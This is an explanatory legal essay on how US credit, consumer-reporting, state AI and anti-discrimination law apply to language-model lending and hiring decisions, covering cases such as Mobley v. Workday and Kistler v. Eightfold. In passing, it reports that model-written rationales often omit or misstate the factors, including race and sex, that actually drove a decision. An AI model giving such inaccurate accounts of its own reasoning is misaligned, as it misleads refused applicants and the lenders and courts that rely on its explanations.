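The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. It also requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the reasons or instructions for getting them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets requirements for these reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, explained in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that they must be specific, be the principal reasons for the refusal, and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

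The CFPB publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but a lender can't just tick the closest one. If it considers only references from banks, it should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the broader "insufficient credit references". A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The lender must disclose such a factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but it does not have to explain the connection.

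The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can identify its principal reasons for refusing credit. In one accepted method, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose those who only just passed average 30 points for income, 20 for time in their current job and 15 for existing debts, and a refused applicant gets 28, 6 and 14. Her shortfalls are 2, 14 and 1, so the main reason is her short time in the job. This method requires a separate score for each factor, which a language model does not produce.

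### When a language model reads the loan application

Suppose a self-employed translator asks for a loan of $12,000. The lender pastes her application and six months of bank statements into a prompt, and a language model refuses her, with a rationale that mentions irregular income. The lender reruns the application many times, changing one detail at a time. Evening out her monthly income hardly affects how often the model refuses. Changing her occupation to "accountant" while keeping her income the same halves the refusal rate.

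| What the notice gives as the reason | Would it satisfy Regulation B? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending standards" | No, because it names no factor |
| "Our AI system rated your application as high risk" | No, for the same reason |
| "Irregular income", copied from the model's rationale | No, because the tests show that it hardly mattered |
| "Insufficient projected income" | Probably not, because this is the lender's guess at why her occupation counted |
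| "Your occupation as a self-employed translator" | Probably, if no other factor mattered as much |

The fourth notice resembles a CFPB example in which an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession. Even if the lender believes that the profession predicts low earnings, it still has to name the profession.

Lenders that use language models are perhaps most likely to send a notice that omits the real reasons for a refusal, because the model supplies a rationale with every decision, and experiments have shown that such rationales often leave out factors that affected the decision. A lender that copies them into its notices could therefore break the law without realising it.

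Tests like this lender's are the closest substitute for comparing points, but Regulation B was not written for them. A language model in a sense "considers" every word of the application, so the requirement to state the principal reasons is more useful, because it forces the lender to find out which details had the largest effects. If the model approves the same application in 40% of runs, the translator's refusal was partly due to chance, which the sample form does not list as a reason.

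### Two circulars, one of them withdrawn

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing someone, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. They may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving such reasons. Lenders would therefore have to deal with an algorithm's opacity before it affected applicants. The 2023 circular on sample forms repeated that the duty applies even when lenders do not understand their technology well enough to comply.

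The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Whether Circular 2023-03 is still in effect is less clear, but this matters little because the CFPB described its circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The 2023 circular's guidance to lenders on accuracy and specificity is based on the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary, which remain in force. Its statement about "black-box" models is easier to challenge, because the only authority it cites for this is the withdrawn circular.

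The withdrawal therefore changed what lenders can expect from the federal regulator more than it changed their duties. A lender might now argue in court that approximate reasons are enough when nobody can interpret the model, but the requirement to describe the factors "actually" considered has no exception for complex systems. Refused borrowers can themselves sue under ECOA for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. But a borrower who receives a false notice with specific, plausible reasons will seldom know to sue.

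### Whether a hiring score is a consumer report

If the payroll applicant had applied to an American company, neither ECOA nor Regulation B would have helped her, because they cover only credit. The lawsuit *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether job applicants can use another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. Despite its name, the Act also protects people whom employers and landlords judge using consumer reports. These are, roughly, reports about a person's character, reputation or circumstances from a company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others. A criminal background check is a common example.

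In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which supplies hiring software to large employers. According to *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the company uses its own large language model to score and rank candidates. The complaint alleges that Eightfold compiles data scraped from online sources, including social media profiles (Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the plaintiffs object to secret scores from 0 to 5 for an applicant's "likelihood of success". The software also allegedly labels people as, for example, a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human reads their applications (Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

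The plaintiffs argue that these scores and profiles are consumer reports. If they are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission before obtaining one. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer would have to give her a copy and a description of her rights, and she could dispute anything inaccurate. Because the claim is about secrecy, the plaintiffs do not have to show that the scores were discriminatory or why anyone received a low one, and a court can provide a remedy without knowing how the model works.

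In 2015 a federal court in California rejected this kind of argument, holding that LinkedIn's reference searches were not consumer reports. The searches showed recruiters which people in their networks had worked at the same company as the applicant at the same time (Mintz, 2015). The decision may not help Eightfold much, because a list of possible references is quite different from a prediction of how well someone will do the job.

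A vendor may have a better defence if its tool reads only what the applicant sent to the employer. It could argue that it gathers no information about her and only supplies software that the employer uses to evaluate the applications it receives. The tool used on the payroll applicant works this way, so she might gain nothing even if Kistler and Bhaumik win.

If the FCRA did apply, she would gain less than a refused borrower does. She could have a wrong date corrected, but she would struggle to show that a prediction such as 61 is inaccurate. A company that relies on a credit score must disclose the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, but the Act has no such rule for hiring scores. It also allows reporting agencies to leave "risk scores" and "predictors" out of the files they send to people who request them. The copy she receives from the employer might therefore be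 her only chance to see the score.

Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March 2026 and had until 20 April to ask the court to dismiss the claims, according to AI CERTs. In October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the lawsuit as testing whether the FCRA covers AI scoring tools. Until a court decides that question, employers can't be sure whether they owe applicants these notices.

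### Colorado's new law and its draft rules

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which imposed a duty of reasonable care and required impact assessments, never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, which drops both requirements and focuses on transparency, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas that include jobs, housing, lending and public benefits.

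The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to tell people that it uses an automated tool before the tool materially influences a decision about them. A prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also tell the person how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data it used.

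She can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data, but not a score or prediction. She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the tool, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind its output. If the vendor cannot identify those factors, the company will struggle to provide the review the law describes.

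The Act does not expressly require reasons for the refusal. In August 2026, the state's attorney general proposed adding this requirement in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The draft requires companies to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a score was among those reasons, the company must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If a company refuses an applicant a job because the tool inferred her socioeconomic status from her employment history and location, the company must tell her so in the notice.

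The draft also states that a company does not comply if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the tool's influence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers that they could not use a tool for Colorado jobs if its vendor cannot supply these reasons. Colorado would apply to hiring much the same rule that the CFPB had stopped promoting for credit.

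Under this draft, the logistics company's letter to the payroll applicant might read: "An automated system scored all 240 applications, and our recruiter opened the 20 with the highest scores. You scored 61 out of 100. The principal reason was your eighteen months without an employer." The company could write the first two sentences from its records, but it would have to test the model to write the third honestly.

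The August draft, however, would let an employer that must send an FCRA notice use that notice instead, if it added information about the tool and the applicant's rights under Colorado law. In the draft's example, an employer uses a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews and sends FCRA notices to the other 77. The substitution makes sense for a lender, whose ECOA notice already contains reasons, but it leaves a gap for job applicants, because their FCRA notices need not contain any. If the plaintiffs in *Kistler* win, some Colorado applicants could therefore receive a copy of their report but no explanation of why they were rejected.

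The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. For that hearing, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. One is to a presumption that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it. This presumption would largely spare applicants the problem of proof that has divided German courts. Crenshaw argues that it confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. But the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reached it independently, and the employer is much better placed than the applicant to know.

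The Chamber also opposes giving people their final scores, partly because recipients might use them to work out a model's logic. That risk seems small if each applicant sees one score, though it grows if many people pool their results. The state has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber considers too vague for companies to rely on.

A lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed in April 2026 against the new law's predecessor could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended. However, the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, as does a comparison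 of state rules from late November.

### California's exception for hiring

The comparison in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) covers new California regulations that take effect on the same day. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only to tools that make significant decisions without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they understand the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter never opened application number 74, so the payroll applicant's rejection would probably be covered if the employer were large enough.

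The applicant could then ask for the tool's output, how it processed her information and how the company used the result. Businesses must also generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. But a business is exempt from this duty if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the tool doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant who suspects discrimination would therefore have to challenge the company's claim to the exemption before she could get an appeal, which might have been her easiest remedy.

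In early December 2026, most of these state rights are still to come:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What a refused person can get |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | In force | The specific principal reasons for a refusal of credit |
| FCRA | In force, but its application to AI hiring scores is disputed | Notice, a copy of the report and a chance to dispute errors |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies from January 2027 unless delayed | Notice, details of the tool, correction of data and sometimes human review; reasons under the draft rules |
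| California's regulations | Apply from January 2027 | Notice, access to the output and, with exceptions, an opt-out or appeal |

Some laws already require employers to disclose their use of AI. New York City has required notice of certain automated hiring tools since 2023, and Illinois has required employers to tell applicants about AI in hiring since January 2026. Connecticut's new law, in force since October, requires companies that announce large layoffs to disclose whether AI was a factor. California's legislature sent the governor a bill, SB 947, on the use of AI to fire or discipline workers. None of these measures requires employers to tell job applicants why they were rejected.

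### What a notice reveals about discrimination

A lender that knows race counted against an applicant will not list it among the reasons for refusal, because that would admit a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also requires the notice. A lender using a language model may not know that race counted. It could in good faith send an applicant a notice citing her debts, even though the model would have approved her with the same debts and a different name. The notice would then make her less likely to suspect discrimination, and she might spend a year paying off debts that were not the reason for the refusal.

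A specific reason gives a rejected borrower something to test. If the notice cites her debts, and her expert can rerun the application, he can lower them to a level typical of successful borrowers and see whether the model still refuses her. If her chances hardly change, the lender has probably broken its duty to give accurate reasons, even if nobody discovers what did affect the decision. This may be easier to prove than discrimination, because it doesn't require guessing which characteristic mattered. She would need access to the model for this test, and the notice does not provide it.

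Notices can also reveal factors that stand in for a protected characteristic. A borrower who learns that her neighbourhood counted against her has reason to ask who lives in the neighbourhoods the lender favours. The CFPB points out that disclosing a factor does not make its use lawful. But such clues have been less useful under Regulation B since 2026, when the CFPB removed indirect discrimination from the regulation's scope.

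One person's notice contains no information about anyone else. A regulator or lawyer who collected thousands of notices could look for patterns, including in the number of reasons given. In the mortgage experiment, Mistral-7B often listed more reasons for refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods. A regulator or lawyer might notice a similar difference in real notices, unless lenders had shortened each list to the main few reasons.

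The duty to give reasons may do more good before a lender refuses anyone than afterwards. To write accurate notices, the lender has to find out which information affects its model's output. If it finds that neighbourhood does, it must either disclose this or remove the information from the prompt. The CFPB describes preventing discrimination as one purpose of these notices. But a lender that tests only the factors it is willing to print will vary income, debts and occupation, and may never check whether changing the applicant's name changes the output.

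Another weakness of Colorado's notices is that only the attorney general can enforce them. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. A rejected applicant who received a false explanation could complain to him, but she could not sue over the notice itself. She could still sue for discrimination under existing law. In that suit, the tool's version number might help her more than the stated reasons, because her expert could use it to identify the right model and test it before the vendor replaces it.

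## Proving discrimination in court: intent, effects and a narrowing choice

An American job applicant who sues over a rejection can claim disparate treatment (direct discrimination), disparate impact (indirect discrimination) or both. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on workplace discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while separate statutes cover age and disability. Only a disparate-treatment claim depends on why the company rejected her, so an opaque model is likely to obstruct it much more than a disparate-impact claim. But since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact.

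### How claimants usually prove intent

Few employers admit to discriminating, so courts let claimants prove intent indirectly. The usual method comes from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. The applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the employer turned her down and kept looking or hired someone else. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her. Finally, she has to show that this reason is a pretext and not the real one. She might point out that the employer's story has changed, that it applied a rule only to her, or that it hired a less qualified man.

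The payroll applicant could probably complete the first step. The logistics company would reply that its recruiter opened only the twenty highest-scoring applications and that hers ranked 74th. This is true, and the recruiter believed it. Several federal appeals courts hold that a reason the employer honestly believed is not a pretext, even if it was mistaken. She would therefore have to show that her sex lowered her score. The usual evidence would help little, because nobody at the company chose the score or can be caught giving inconsistent explanations for it.

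In *Furnco v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court explained that the indirect method works because discrimination becomes the likely explanation once a court has ruled out all the legitimate reasons for a rejection. A human recruiter has a fairly short list of plausible reasons, but a language model's score can depend on layout, wording and chance, so nobody can rule out every innocent cause one by one. A paired test avoids this problem by changing only the applicant's name.

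The lorry driver would fail at the first step of the *McDonnell Douglas* method because she had no heavy-goods licence. But the method is optional. She could instead present her expert's results, since they showed that her name lowered her score.

### Whether a model can intend to discriminate

Companies act through people, so courts normally look for the intent of someone who made or influenced the decision. If the vendor had written a prompt telling the model to mark women down, the vendor's intent would be clear. The outcome is much less clear if nobody at the company or the vendor knew that the model was marking women down.

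Under existing law, an employer can be liable if a prejudiced supervisor sets out to get someone dismissed and an unprejudiced manager relies on the supervisor's report. A recruiter who relies on a model's biased score resembles that manager. But the rule requires the supervisor to have intended the harm, and it is doubtful that a model can intend anything in the legal sense. Cen and colleagues say this is why claims about algorithms typically use disparate impact. They add that some people are reconsidering, because the written reasoning of some models seems to state their intentions. The hiring experiments give little reason to rely on that reasoning, since it often left out race and sex even when these had changed the decision.

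A more promising argument does not depend on the model's state of mind. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city agency required women to pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination because of sex, since a man would have paid less, and nobody had to show that the agency disliked women. A claimant could make the same argument about a model that scores a CV lower when it carries a woman's name. The company would answer that the city knowingly put sex into its formula, while nobody chose to make the model use it. Courts have not yet settled which argument is right.

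Proof that someone knew about the bias would help, but might not be enough. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court requires proof that a decision-maker acted at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A vendor that learned of a disparity and kept selling its tool for the money could argue it acted in spite of the harm.

### But-for cause and motivating factor

The claimant also has to connect the protected characteristic to the rejection, and the law has two standards for this. A characteristic is a *but-for* cause if the employer would have decided differently without it. It need not be the only cause. A characteristic is a *motivating factor* if it played a part in the decision, even if other factors did too.

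In the earlier example, the payroll applicant's name and employment gap each lowered her score by 8 points, and changing the name alone would not have got her an interview. Her sex was therefore not a but-for cause, but it could be a motivating factor because it contributed to the low score.

Congress wrote the motivating-factor standard into Title VII in 1991. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can declare the violation, order the employer to stop and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or the job. This standard applies to race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court requires but-for causation for age claims and for race claims under a statute from 1866.

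The choice of standard matters when a model's output varies. The payroll applicant's expert could show only that her name accounted for at least 27% of the chance of her rejection, well short of more likely than not. She might still show that her name was a motivating factor, since it lowered her chances in every run. The employer would then have to prove that it would have rejected her anyway, and would face much the same uncertainty. An older man with the same test results for his age could not use the motivating-factor standard and would probably lose. Even under Title VII, the employer could object that a factor inside a model doesn't "motivate" anyone, which raises the unsettled question about intent again.

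### What a disparate-impact claim requires

Disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers the consequences of hiring practices. Congress added disparate-impact claims to the statute's text in 1991.

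The claimant starts by showing a disparity. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose that half of the 240 applicants for the payroll job were women, and that the top twenty contained 6 women and 14 men. The selection rates are then 5% and 11.7%, and the ratio is 0.43. But the numbers are small, and the test used earlier for the payroll applicant's runs gives *z* ≈ 1.87, slightly less than the two standard deviations that courts commonly look for. With the same rates over ten vacancies of the same size, *z* would rise to about 5.9. A claimant therefore needs the company's records of many decisions.

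She must also identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. If she says it is the employment gap, she has to show how the model treats gaps, but if she says it is the use of the tool to rank applicants, she needs only the results. Under Title VII, if she shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Opacity could therefore make this requirement easier to meet.

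The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It could do this without interpreting the model, by checking whether people with higher scores turned out to be better payroll administrators. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less effect on her group.

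| Claim | What someone must prove | Who proves it | Does it require the model's reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A qualified applicant lost out | Applicant | No |
| Treatment | The stated reason is not the real one | Applicant | Usually, unless a paired test can replace them |
| Treatment | Someone intended to discriminate | Applicant | No, but it requires evidence about people, and it may fail if nobody knew |
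| Treatment | The characteristic caused or contributed to the rejection | Applicant | Not always, since repeated tests can estimate its effect |
| Impact | One group did worse | Applicant | No, only everyone's results |
| Impact | A particular practice caused this | Applicant | Not if the practice is the tool as a whole |
| Impact | The practice is job-related and necessary | Employer | No, but an employer that can't explain a score may struggle to defend it |
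| Impact | An equally effective, less discriminatory alternative exists | Applicant | No, but it may require data about the model |

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of these rules for AI began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his allegations. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards, and every application failed. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

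Workday replied that it only supplies software and that the law covers employers. Judge Rita Lin held in July 2024 that Title VII and the statutes on age and disability also cover an employer's agents. She also held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. It made no difference that software performed the task instead of a person. Lin gave the example of a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so Lin concluded that it seemed nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

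Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed in the same ruling. Lin (2024) held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. She allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue. Nobody had explained any of his rejections, but these claims did not require an explanation at that stage.

In May 2025 Lin let other applicants over forty join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this preliminary step is low. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) reasoned that the applicants shared the question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over forty. Workday had argued that its effects could vary between employers, for instance if a tool trained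 itself on each employer's staff. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Lin rejected this and identified the shared injury as losing the chance to compete on an equal footing. That definition suits people judged by a language model, such as the payroll applicant, who could well prove that she competed at a disadvantage even though she cannot prove that she would have got the interview under a man's name.

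Lin's rulings in 2026 show how much a claimant has to know at the start. In March she held that applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age, although two federal appeals courts disagree. But she dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because, as HR Dive reports, the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. An applicant can hardly know this before the vendor discloses anything. The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools use signs correlated with illness, such as interruptions in employment and medical leave. Workday disputed only whether the plaintiffs were allowed to add these allegations, not whether they were sufficient, and the claim went ahead in June (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). So the plaintiff had to allege a plausible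 mechanism but did not yet have to prove it. Lin also let claims under California law proceed, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused Workday an early appeal on the age ruling.

Evidence has been harder to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling by Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge handling disclosure. She let Workday withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also held that Workday did not control its customers' records of applicants, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools and the reports might show what it knew about disparities.

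Companies can publish favourable tests while keeping others confidential. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an outside firm's analysis of how one tool graded applicants for Workday's own jobs. The firm, Secretariat, found no evidence of disparate impact. Its analysis covered six months of applications from US residents in the five most popular job profiles in the New York City area, and Workday cautions that results may differ elsewhere.

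On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. The Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their claim that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 alone. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says they describe being rejected or hearing nothing in the same way whether the employer was one of the 112 that had switched on one of the disputed features or one of nearly 500 that had not. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert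 did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

These are a defendant's arguments, and Lin has not ruled on them. They concern missing records rather than unreadable model weights. An applicant can't easily show that a tool scored her if the vendor says the employers hold the data and the employers refer her back to the vendor. The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

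The case may not involve a language model. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight grades how well an application fits, from A to D, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data. The plaintiffs allege that the tools learn from employers' existing staff. Workday denies this and says the tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Since Mobley's applications go back to 2017, at least some of his rejections probably involved older technology. The rulings should still apply to language models, because Lin asked what task the employers had delegated, not how the software works.

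### The federal government abandons disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley in April 2024 with a brief arguing that Workday could be liable (Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024)). But in April 2025, about three weeks before Lin allowed the age group to form, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department quotes the order's objection that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' results differ. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory.

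In credit, too, the CFPB's amended Regulation B, in effect since 21 July 2026, no longer recognises claims based on effects alone. The self-employed translator who was refused a loan could still complain that her lender treated her worse because of her ethnic origin. If she argued only that marking down her occupation harms one ethnic group more than others, she would no longer have a claim under the regulation.

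The most ambitious step came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argues from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, the office reasons, so an employer that could be liable for any such difference will be tempted to adjust its decisions by race to even out the results. In the office's view, the law would then cause the discrimination it forbids.

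The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the case as proof that the pressure is real even where no liability exists, though it could also be read as proof that the law already restrains employers who overreact.

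It proposes to save the statute by treating disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- An employer need show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless the claimant shows otherwise.
- The claimant must set out facts in her complaint showing that a specific practice caused the disparity, and later prove it.
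- She must also prove that an alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking its cost into account.

The office cites *Louisiana v. Callais* for support. In that 2026 decision, the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act as requiring a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

### The critics' reply and what survives

The National Women's Law Center replies in *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* that the law has never punished disparities alone. A claimant must connect the disparity to a practice, and the employer is not liable if it can justify the practice and nobody can offer a better one. The Center adds that removing an unjustified barrier, such as an irrelevant credit check, helps everyone the barrier excluded, whatever their race or sex. It also objects that *Callais* concerned voting and a different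 constitutional amendment.

The critics have the better case on the wording of Title VII. In 1991 Congress deliberately gave employers the burden of demonstrating business necessity, and they have very little to demonstrate if a practice only has to be helpful to count as necessary. The constitutional question is more open, since the Supreme Court left it undecided in *Ricci*, and *Callais* suggests that the Court might now be receptive to a constitutional challenge.

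The opinion binds executive agencies but not courts. The Center points to a March 2026 decision in which a federal court in California rejected the same office's reading of another statute, which governs how the CFPB is funded. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers that the opinion does not amend Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain. Because the opinion is advice, a court is most likely to test it in a private lawsuit in which an employer raises the constitutional argument as a defence.

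| Kind of decision | What has changed | What a refused person can still do about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs: race, religion, sex | Federal agencies have dropped the theory | Sue under Title VII, which is unchanged |
| Jobs: age | The same | Sue under the age statute, though appeals courts disagree about applicants and the employer's defence is easier |
| Credit | Regulation B excludes effects since July 2026 | Argue that the underlying Act still allows the claim, with uncertain prospects |
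| Housing and home loans | Federal support has weakened | Sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 to cover effects |
| Any of these, in some states | Nothing | Sue under state law, as the plaintiffs are doing in California |

The Fair Housing Act is especially useful against lenders because it covers mortgages. A borrower refused a mortgage because of her neighbourhood could use it even though Regulation B no longer helps her. The Act would not help the translator, who wanted an ordinary loan.

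### Why the retreat makes opacity more expensive

Disparate impact was the route that didn't require claimants to know the model's reasons, though it did require data. A federal agency can demand the records of all 240 applicants before anyone has filed a lawsuit, but the payroll applicant can't. She must still take her complaint to the EEOC before she sues under Title VII. She may sue even if the agency does nothing, but she or her lawyers then have to pay for the statistics and fight for access to them. If they can't afford to, she is left with a claim about intent, the kind of claim that opacity hinders most.

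The proposed limits would make her case even harder to prove if courts adopted them. The logistics company could say that its tool helps by saving the recruiter from reading 240 applications. It would also claim that a CV score is a selection procedure like an aptitude test, and so job-related until she proves otherwise. The company would not have to show that a score of 61 measures anything about payroll work. An employer that cannot say what its scores measure takes a legal risk under the traditional rule, but the proposed rule would shift most of that risk to the applicant. She would also need facts about causation in her first filing, as the cancer survivor did in her disability claim.

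Employers also have less reason to look for bias. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company that finds that its model scores Black applicants lower might therefore hesitate to change it, although the same opinion bases liability on refusing an equally good alternative with less disparate impact. Removing names from CVs should be safe, since the office lists blind auditions among acceptable procedures. It is less clear whether an employer may drop a criterion, such as employment gaps, because of whom it excludes. Bloomberg Government reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

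### Showing that a fairer model exists

The last element of a disparate-impact claim, showing that the company could have used a less discriminatory model, can be the most expensive. An applicant might seem to need to build such a model to prove this. Cen and colleagues describe a claimant who tries, but she cannot afford the computing power to train a comparable model and cannot collect enough data. When she asks for the developer's data, or for the model itself as a starting point, the developer invokes trade secrets and the judge agrees.

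They propose that she prove only that a fairer model is possible. Every model has two relevant measurements. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. If *y* is 1 for a person who would do the job well and 0 for one who would not, and *p* is the model's predicted probability that *y* is 1, the loss is the average of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Its *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups' selection rates:

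|P(selected | group A) − P(selected | group B)|

For each size of gap, there is a lowest loss that any model can achieve. Plotted on a graph, these lowest losses form a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the curve can become fairer only by predicting worse, but a model well above it has less discriminatory alternatives that predict no worse. If the contested model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 7 percentage points, and the curve shows that a gap of 3 points is achievable at the same loss, the claimant has shown that the other 4 points were avoidable.

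Tracing this curve directly would mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead derive a formula for an upper bound on it that depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. The claimant trains small models, as few as seven, fits the formula to their results, and extrapolates to the size of the contested model. Because the formula gives an upper bound, a contested model that does worse than the bound can be improved, provided the formula's assumptions hold. She needs four things:

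- test data, which both sides should already have from the earlier steps
- a small sample of the training data
- an estimate of the contested model's size
- an estimate of how much data the developer trained it on

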